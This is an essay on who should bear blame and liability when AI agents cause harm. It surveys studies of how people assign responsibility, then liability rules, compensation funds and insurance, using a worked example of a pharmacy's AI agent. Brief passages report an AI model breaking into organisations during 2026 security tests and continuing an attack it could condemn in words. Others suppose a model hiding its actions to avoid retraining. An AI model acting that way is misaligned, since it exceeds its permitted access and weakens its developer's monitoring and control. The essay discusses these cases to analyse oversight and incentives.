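A further study added the developer, which had either ignored a test showing that the system could attack banks or never run such tests. People rated the developer as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer hardly changed their view of the AI, but it lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money. These ratings fell even though the new story also said that the user had left the system unsupervised, which should have counted against him.

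These last comparisons are less reliable than the others because Carro and Lagnado recruited the groups at different times instead of randomly assigning people to a story with or without a developer. The direction of the difference is still plausible, since a careless developer gives people a second human to blame besides the user.

### Working alongside an AI

People can also blame a human more because an AI was involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 people. In each, a bank employee works on loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An audit then finds that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, but doesn't show which member caused it. Participants moved a slider to divide responsibility between the two.

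| Study | Who judged | Employee's share with an AI partner | With a human partner | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People imagining themselves as the employee | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | Observers, falsified client finances | About 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | Observers, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | People imagining themselves as the employee | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
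| 4 | Observers | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | People imagining themselves as the employee | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The employee's share of the blame was always higher with an AI partner, even when participants were judging themselves and could easily have blamed the software. It made little difference whether the team had falsified clients' finances or merely mixed up file numbers.

Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as less free to choose. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the effect. Two other explanations, that working with AI threatens people's self-worth and that people see less of a mind in the AI, did not account for it. The evidence for autonomy is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have chosen a rating that justified their answer. Carro and Lagnado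 provide better support because they changed the AI's autonomy in the story, and blame changed with it.

### Why the results seem to conflict

People readily blame machines in some of these experiments and protect them at the expense of humans in others, but much of this conflict comes from what each experiment compares. Nyilasy and colleagues compare an AI partner with a human one. Their observers gave the AI about 35 points out of 100 for responsibility, which is a lot for software, but they gave a human colleague in the same position 45 to 49. Kneer and Christen likewise found that people held a robot pilot responsible, but less so than a human pilot. In an older study, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, almost 5,000 people judged accidents in which both the human and the car had made a mistake, and they also put more of the blame on the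 human.

The stories also differ in what participants know. They know that the AI chose the crime in the bank-hacking story, but nobody knows who made the mistake in the lending story, so participants have to rely on their general ideas about employees and software. If the audit had found that the AI rejected qualified applicants against the employee's advice, participants would probably have put more of the blame on the AI.

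Finally, the answers depend on whom people are allowed to blame and how.

| Experiment | Parties people could blame | How they answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart and Kneer | Jarvis only | One scale |
| Kneer and Christen | Pilot and commander | A scale for each |
| Carro and Lagnado | User and AI, and in one study the developer | A scale for each |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Employee and partner | One slider between the two |

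The slider made participants give the employee every point they took from the AI. It left out the bank and the company that sold it the software, so participants who mainly blamed either of them couldn't say so. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) shows how much this can matter. When people could divide responsibility among four parties, they gave an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and only 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, though the link with the company's share was fairly weak.

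### When the machine can't bear any fault

A real jury can't assign fault to an AI system, because no court treats one as a legal person. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, investigated what happens to the blame jurors would have given it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each, drawn from four: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a deletion of business data. The mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that the AI couldn't bear any.

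About 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or the user on the second attempt, although the deployer might seem the natural party to take it over, as an employer does for an employee. One participant first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. On the second attempt, the victim's share rose to 25% and the user's to 45%, while the deployer's fell to 30%.

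The figure of 71 somewhat overstates the problem. A juror who scales up everyone else's share to cover the AI's will give the victim and the user a little more without changing her mind about either. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, they found a shift towards the victim or the user in 26 of 95 judgments. Some of these shifts may be noise, because no comparison group divided the fault twice without being told that the AI couldn't bear any.

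Even a modest shift of blame onto a victim can cost her a lot of money. If her losses are $100,000 and her share of the fault rises from 10% to 25%, her compensation falls from $90,000 to $75,000 under the rule that reduces damages in proportion to fault. Under the stricter rule of contributory negligence, she gets nothing if she is at all at fault.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for all the damages the victim is entitled to, whatever their own share of the fault. This would help a victim when the user had no money, but she would still bear the part of the fault that jurors had shifted to her. It might be simpler to tell jurors to count the AI's conduct as the deployer's. Courts already do something similar with employees. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer,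 and the court added the two.

### Reputation and desert

These results help predict whose reputation will suffer when an AI agent makes a mistake. Suppose a newspaper reports that a pharmacy's AI agent sent a patient a double dose. If the story describes a pharmacist working alongside the agent and doesn't explain who made the mistake, readers will probably blame the pharmacist more than if she had been working with a human colleague. If it adds that the developer never tested the model on dosages, much of the blame will probably move to the developer, and the pharmacist's share will fall more than the machine's. If Jarvis Ltd. is a guide, readers will show the pharmacy little leniency for being a company.

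Such predictions are more reliable about the direction of an effect than about its size. The participants were rating made-up stories, and none had to decide whether to change pharmacies. Most lived in rich, English-speaking countries. The earlier experiments were also done before AI agents were widely used, and people's views may change as they get used to working with these agents.

Findings about whom people blame don't establish who deserves it. Participants do consider some of the right things, such as what an agent knew, whether it broke a norm and how free it was to choose. They also blame a company as they would a person, which shows that corporate blame is an ordinary practice and not just a philosopher's invention. But an ordinary practice can be mistaken. In the lending studies, many participants took responsibility for a mistake that, for all they knew, the software had made.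 *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) argues that our urge to punish someone when a robot does harm can't justify punishing anyone if there is no clear candidate for blame.

Someone who thinks that our practices of holding people responsible make them responsible might give these ratings more weight. Even on that view, the blame has to be fitting, and some of the ratings change for reasons unrelated to anyone's conduct. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the bank-hacking AI as two components, a language model that planned the crime and a tool that carried it out. The user had still asked only for money, but received a blame rating of 28 instead of 50.

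## How each allocation changes the incentive to deploy safely

A company has more reason to prevent a harm when it expects to bear a larger share of the loss, whether in money or customers. Who pays therefore affects how safely companies deploy AI agents, though it doesn't settle who deserves blame. Much of the economic theory comes from work on accidents in general by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

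### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent has a 2% chance of developing a fault that sends wrong doses to many patients at once, causing $100 million of harm. The developer could spend $300,000 training the model to query unusual doses. The pharmacy, as deployer, could spend the same amount on spot checks. Each precaution would halve the chance of harm.

If neither company takes care, the expected harm is 2% of $100 million, or $2.0 million. If one does, the total cost is $1.0 million of expected harm plus $0.3 million for the precaution, or $1.3 million. If both do, the total is $0.5 million of expected harm plus $0.6 million for precautions, or $1.1 million. The total cost is therefore lowest when both take care.

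Now suppose the law makes the developer pay a fixed share of any harm and the pharmacy pay the rest. If the pharmacy is already careful, the developer's precaution reduces the expected harm by $0.5 million, so it is worth at least $0.3 million to the developer only if the developer bears at least 60% of the harm. The same is true of the pharmacy. They can't both bear 60%, so no fixed split makes both careful.

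If the pharmacy is careless, the developer's precaution prevents twice as much harm, and a share of 30% is enough. With an equal split, then, each company would take care only if the other didn't, and both may fail to take care because each is waiting for the other.

A fault rule solves this problem because a company pays only if it skipped a precaution it should have taken. If the pharmacy is careful and the developer isn't, the developer alone is at fault and faces $1.0 million in expected damages to save $0.3 million. The same is true of the pharmacy if the roles are reversed. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, proves a similar result for injurers and victims who can both reduce a risk.

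The law could also expose each company to the whole loss. If the harm occurred, each would pay $100 million, half to the patients and half to the state as a fine. Each company's precaution would then save it $0.5 million, whatever share the other paid.

| Who pays | Who takes care | Expected harm plus precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company | Neither | $2.0 million |
| The developer alone | The developer | $1.3 million |
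| The deployer alone | The deployer | $1.3 million |
| Both, half each | One of them, unless each waits for the other | $1.3 million |
| Whichever is at fault | Both | $1.1 million |
| Both, each in full | Both | $1.1 million |

The last two rules lead to the same precautions but can lead the companies to different decisions about whether to offer the service. Suppose the agent would earn the companies $0.9 million in total. Under a fault rule, they would spend $0.6 million on precautions, owe nothing for any harm and offer the service, although it costs society $1.1 million. Shavell calls this an excessive level of activity. Under full exposure, they would expect to pay $1.6 million in precautions, damages and fines, so they would abandon even a service worth $1.3 million, although society would be better off with it.

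A fault rule is also harder for courts to apply. Under strict liability, a court only has to establish the harm and who caused it, but under a fault rule it must also decide which precautions were worth taking. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests that a "reasonable AI developer" standard could consider how robust the safeguards were, what human oversight the developer provided for and how it constrained the model in training. Some precautions are harder to verify. A court can find out whether an engineer opened the test transcripts, but it can hardly determine how attentively she read them, and Shavell points out that a fault rule gives no incentive to take care that a court can't observe.

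Companies can sometimes fix a bad rule by contract. A developer that bore the whole loss could pay the pharmacy $0.3 million to do spot checks, and save $0.5 million in expected damages. But the developer would have to be able to tell whether the pharmacy was doing the checks.

### When the company can't pay

The example so far assumes that both companies could pay $100 million. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyzes injurers who can't pay for all the harm they cause. A company with $40 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it treats a $100 million harm as if it were a $40 million harm.

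Suppose the developer has $40 million in assets and is solely liable, and the pharmacy is careful for reasons of its own, such as its reputation. The developer's precaution costs $0.3 million and would reduce the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%. That reduces its expected liability by 0.5% of $40 million, or $0.2 million, so the developer skips the precaution. It would need at least $60 million in assets for the precaution to be worth taking.

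A fault rule works better here. A careless developer faces a 1% chance of losing $40 million, an expected loss of $0.4 million, but it can escape liability by spending $0.3 million on care. Under this rule, $30 million in assets is enough to make that spending worthwhile. Shavell proves that the problem is in general less severe under a fault rule, because taking proper care removes the liability, whereas under strict liability it only makes liability less likely.

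How many AI companies are in this position depends on the size of the harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could clearly survive a $20 billion liability, that OpenAI and Anthropic might if investors put in more money, and that most smaller start-ups would go bankrupt. His figures are now out of date. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The leading developers can therefore afford to pay for a $100 million harm, but a contractor that connects a model to a pharmacy's ordering system may well be unable to.

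### Blaming the developer

Making the developer pay affects how it trains, tests and releases its models. This is the most valuable conduct to change, because improving a model protects patients at every pharmacy that uses it. But the pharmacy no longer has any financial reason to do spot checks.

Strict liability may also lead a company to stop looking for its own mistakes. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen made this argument about corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). Monitoring prevents some wrongdoing, but it also uncovers wrongdoing that the authorities would have missed, and the company has to pay for it.

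Suppose a developer's models cause ten incidents a year, each doing $1 million of harm, and outsiders trace only 20% of them to the developer. The developer expects to pay $2 million. If it reviews its logs, it prevents four of the incidents, but 60% of the other six are traced to it, and it expects to pay $3.6 million. The review prevents $4 million of harm but leaves the developer $1.6 million worse off.

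Anthropic discovered the 2026 test intrusions by reviewing its own records. If every discovery had brought a large automatic penalty, Anthropic would have had a financial reason not to review them.

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) proposes very high penalties that the state reduces for companies that monitor, investigate and report. A company that does all three would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. In the example, that is about $1.67 million per detected incident, so the developer expects to pay $6 million, equal to the harm it causes. If the penalty were $5 million for a developer that didn't review its logs, it would expect to pay $10 million. Under these penalties, reviewing the logs saves the developer $4 million.

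Arlen and Kraakman were writing about employees, and part of their case doesn't apply to AI agents. One benefit of corporate liability is that it leads companies to discipline wrongdoers, which deters other employees, but the threat of being fired doesn't deter a model. Their argument about detection still applies well because it doesn't depend on who did the wrong.

Companies can also abuse reduced penalties. *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance* (Laufer, 1999) describes companies and their agents pushing the risk of liability onto each other. A company may buy just enough of a compliance programme to earn leniency, then take less care because it feels protected. A regulator should therefore give a developer credit for finding and reporting incidents, and very little for having a department to find them.

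### Blaming the mixed group

If we blame the mixed group of people and AI agents that runs the pharmacy, the pharmacy still pays, but a company that wants to avoid blame now has a reason to remove people from the process. On Storrs-Fox's view, the group is culpable only if people played an appropriate part in the act. If the company dismissed the pharmacists who review the agent's orders, it would save their wages and no longer be culpable for the wrong dose itself.

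Storrs-Fox intends the opposite, and urges regulators and company leaders to put people where they can stop harm. The penalty for a harm that nobody was in a position to stop should be at least as heavy as the penalty for one that a reviewer missed, so that putting people there is the cheaper option. The company could answer for removing its reviewers, as it would for any other reckless decision.

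Companies might respond by keeping people in name only. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe how this can happen unintentionally when AI agents produce decisions faster than a person can properly check them. Suppose a reviewer can understand 40 changes to a program in a day, and the agents submit 400. She still has to sign off on each one, so she checks whether the automated tests passed and approves it. The company's records look the same as if she had read the code. She has the authority to approve the changes but not the capacity to understand them all, and nobody else has both.

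Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes this worse, because reviewers rely on the results instead of reading the code. Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and is more about who can answer for a decision than how safe the decision is. A good test can catch an error that a tired reviewer would have missed. Still, a company that adds tests and keeps the same number of reviewers hasn't added any moral judgment. They propose making someone responsible for a whole batch of decisions or for the system, which seems right if that person can also slow the agents down.

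### Blaming the deployer

The pharmacy decides what its agent may do without approval, so making the pharmacy pay encourages it to set sensible limits, but it gives the developer much less reason to improve the model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically, with one developer selling model access to several competing businesses, which bear the costs of any accident. The developer first chooses how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over its fee, and each business can pay for further safety training of its own.

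In this model, competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its investment. For example, it won't spend $0.3 million on training that is worth $0.5 million to its customers if its fees would rise by only $0.25 million. Tsoy also considers making the developer liable. This gives it a further incentive to invest, though it may pass some of the cost on through its fees. A legal minimum level of safety raises investment too, but a strict one could drive the developer out of the market. The analysis covers frequent, minor errors such as bad advice, so we can't conclude much from it about catastrophes.

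Holding deployers liable can also backfire if the liability covers employees but not software. Diamantis reports that some corporations are already automating rapidly to limit their liability under rules written for human staff. It is hard to know how common this is, because software also saves wages and companies are unlikely to admit the other motive. To see the incentive, suppose human staff cost $1.0 million a year and cause $0.2 million of expected harm, while an AI agent costs $0.9 million and causes $0.5 million. The staff cost society less, at $1.2 million against $1.4 million. But a company that pays for its employees' mistakes and not its software's compares $1.2 million with $0.9 million, and replaces the staff. Treating the agent as an employee for liability purposes, as Diamantis proposes, would remove this advantage.

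### Blaming named individuals

A company's liability may do little to deter a manager who expects to leave before anything goes wrong. Arlen (2012), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, concludes that deterring corporate crime generally requires penalties for both individuals and companies. Damages alone do little to deter individuals, because few people could pay them. A manager with $1 million would save $5,000 in expected damages by halving a 1% risk. The prospect of prison or losing her career could influence her much more. She may even spend too much on precautions, since the company pays for them.

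The main danger is that the wrong person is blamed. Elish calls this kind of operator a "moral crumple zone" because a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by collapsing in a crash, and an operator can protect a company by taking the blame. In the Uber case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. She had a duty to watch the road, and it was fair to ask why she hadn't, but she didn't design the job, which consisted of watching a car drive itself for hours.

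If an organisation can settle a case by letting an operator take the blame, it has less reason to fix the system, and it might even hire a cheap operator to take the blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar imbalance in current law, which exposes the supervisor who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the memory or search component that caused the error. It draws on Shavell's work to argue that a party that isn't exposed to liability will invest too little in preventing the harm.

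Individual penalties should therefore fall on people who had the authority, information and time to prevent the harm, and the company should remain liable alongside them.

### Sanctioning the model

If a court instead held the model itself liable, the model could pay damages only from money someone had set aside for it. If the developer put $5 million in a fund and owed nothing more, its liability would be capped at that amount. Its precaution would then save it at most $50,000, even with a careless pharmacy.

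List quotes much the same complaint from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who objects that manufacturers who want legal personhood for robots are merely trying to escape responsibility. List replies that personhood for AI systems would no more absolve the people behind them than personhood for companies absolves their directors. This is a good reply about blame but a less reassuring one about money, because limited liability means that a company's shareholders don't have to pay its debts.

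A court could also order the developer to retrain or delete the model. This may well make future harm less likely, but it repairs the model rather than deterring it. A model that has finished training doesn't learn from a penalty unless the developer trains it to, and the developer could do that without a court finding the model liable. If the order reduces the developer's sales, it punishes the developer rather than the model.

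Perhaps a model could respond to a threat it read about before starting a task. But in the replays of Claude Mythos 5's attack, a plain instruction was usually enough to stop it. A model trying to avoid retraining would also have a reason to hide what it had done, which would make its developer's monitoring less effective. So sanctioning a model seems to achieve little that we couldn't achieve by giving orders to its developer. If a legislature wants models to have funds of their own, it should make the developer pay whatever those funds can't cover.

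### Everyone, or nobody

Some accounts spread responsibility to everyone who contributed to a harm, even those who did nothing wrong. The effect on their incentives depends on whether each party bears the whole loss or only a share. Dividing the loss among enough parties can lead them to take as little care as they would if nobody had to pay. Suppose the law divides the $100 million equally among the developer, the pharmacy, the contractor, the company that runs the servers and the publisher of the dosage tables. The developer and the pharmacy now bear 20% each. A precaution isn't worthwhile at that share even when nobody else is careful, so neither takes one, and the expected cost is again $2.0 million.

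Floridi avoids this by assigning full responsibility to everyone. If that meant full liability, though, the publisher would face ruin over a harm it could barely influence, and would probably stop supplying pharmacies. It is better to hold liable only the parties that can substantially reduce the risk. The others can still owe the patients an explanation, as Kiener proposes, which is a small burden and may reveal which precaution was missing.

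If nobody pays, the patients bear the loss, which gives them a reason to check the label. Full compensation can weaken that reason. But patients can do much less than the companies to prevent a wrong dose. Shavell notes that a company may still take care when its victims are its customers, because people pay less for a product they know to be risky. Patients, though, rarely know how often a pharmacy's software makes mistakes. The organisations that Claude broke into weren't customers, so they had no price to negotiate.

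*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a company deploying an AI agent pays the full cost of checking the agent's work, but other companies share the benefit because they learn from the deployer's precedents and tools. If the deployer also bears only a fraction of the harm the agent causes, it checks too little. That fraction approaches zero when enforcement is weak or the harm is slow to appear.

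Sometimes nobody is to blame, but we may still want someone to pay. Da Silva's *When to fill responsibility gaps* (2024) sets out six conditions for filling such a gap. There must be a threat of more than trivial harm, and the gap must be unavoidable or worth permitting. Someone must be able to address the harm, and doing so must achieve something we want from responsibility, such as compensation. There must also be a reason to call on a particular person, and no other way to achieve the same good.

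The last condition is the hardest to apply to AI. A public fund could compensate the patients, so the pharmacy doesn't need to pay if compensation is the only goal. But Trout argues that such funds create the worst incentives of any form of insurance. America's oil spill fund, for example, gets its main income from a fixed tax on each barrel, so a careful company pays the same rate as a careless one. A fund for AI harms would need a levy that varied with risk, or strict safety regulation alongside it.

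### List's licence

List proposes a licence that combines several of these repairs. Regulators would allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the system was fit to be held responsible or its legal representatives took full responsibility for it. Assets, guarantees or insurance could back this up. List also discusses Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka's idea of an "ethical black box", a device like an aircraft's flight recorder that continuously records a system's sensor inputs and internal state.

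It would be risky to license a system on the ground that it is fit to be held responsible. A developer that wanted a licence would have a strong incentive to train its model to give good answers about right and wrong, but Mythos 5 could give such answers about an attack that it then continued. A regulator would therefore have to test how the model behaved during long tasks in which it didn't suspect a test. Even a model that passed would have no money and no control over its own training, so passing shouldn't reduce what its developer owes.

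Transferring all responsibility to a legal representative is more practical. Victims would know whom to sue, and the requirement for assets or insurance would rule out an empty shell company. But the transfer doesn't give everyone a reason to take care. If the pharmacy takes over all the liability, the developer bears none, and the cost is again $1.3 million. The licence should therefore also set out what each company has to do.

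List suggests strict liability as a fallback where a system can't be made into a responsible agent, and expects it to encourage safety and lead owners to buy insurance. Shavell's results suggest this is too optimistic about small companies. A developer with $40 million would have to pay for $100 million of cover, and 60% of its premium would go towards losses it could never have paid itself. A company that cared only about its expected profit wouldn't buy the insurance voluntarily, so List's insurance requirement matters more than his fallback implies.

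Compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to reduce care when they can't (Shavell 2005, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*). In the example, if the pharmacy is careful, an insurer that could see the developer's precaution would lower a fair premium from $1.0 million to $0.5 million, so the developer would spend the $0.3 million on the precaution. If the insurer couldn't see the precaution, the premium would be the same either way, and the developer wouldn't take it.

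This is a good reason to combine insurance with event recorders, as List does, although he presents the recorders mainly as a way to reconstruct accidents. A compulsory recorder would also partly solve the problem Arlen identified, because a company could no longer avoid discovering its mistakes by not keeping logs. It could still leave the logs unread, unless its insurer insisted on reading them.

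The licence would also exclude some useful companies with few assets, and somebody would have to decide which settings count as high-stakes. A pharmacy probably would count, but a regulator might easily have overlooked Anthropic's security tests, since nobody expected them to affect the outside world.

### Are insurers willing to do this?

In 2026 many insurers seemed keener to avoid AI risks than to price them. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to their general liability policies. One excludes bodily injury, property damage and some other harms arising from generative AI. A pharmacy with this clause in its policy might not be covered for a wrong dose. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking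 state regulators for permission to use the clauses. Carrier Management (2026) adds that we may not know how widely insurers use them until policies come up for renewal.

Many other policies don't mention AI. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and that leaving AI unmentioned could lead to disputes over claims. In an interview for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies haven't bought separate cover. Her company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, so she has a commercial interest in the gap, but the new exclusions support her general point.

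Insurers still have little data on businesses that deploy AI. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits in which these businesses barely appear. An insurer can't easily tell from this whether a pharmacy that does spot checks deserves a lower premium than one that doesn't. There is also little evidence so far that AI insurance has made any company more careful.

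Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance would make the most advanced models safer only if governments intervened. He warns against a rule that would require many companies to carry about $100 million of cover each but let insurers exclude catastrophes. Under that rule, he expects the largest developers to use captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would lose money by misjudging the risk. Other insurers would compete on price and use the exclusion.

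Trout would instead require a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover each against specified catastrophes, and would ban captives. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't offer that much, so he wants governments to encourage the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they would own together, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide the cover if they don't. His model is nuclear power, where a specialised insurer employs engineers, inspects the plants and bases its premiums partly on what they find. Developers that insured one another would have a reason to share safety research and watch their most reckless member.

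The proposal suits catastrophes better than the pharmacy case. Trout saw less need to intervene over smaller accidents, partly because brokers in 2025 generally expected existing policies to cover them. He warned that this could change quickly if insurers added exclusions, and insurers have since begun moving toward adding them.

He also argues that insurance works best with strict liability. Under a fault rule, courts tend to compare a company with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry would want every developer to reach the usual standard, but would have less reason to pay for research that might raise it. This is compatible with Shavell's finding that a fault rule gives companies with few assets more reason to take care, which applies when they are uninsured. Once a well-informed insurer covers a developer, strict liability works better because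 the premium reflects all of the expected harm.

Some start-ups hope to solve the problem of observing care by monitoring the agents themselves. Harbor plans to monitor every AI agent its customers run, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This would give control over the agent to a company that loses money when the agent does harm. But Harbor had just raised $10 million, so it couldn't pay for a harm of $100 million either, unless it passed most of the risk on to larger insurers.
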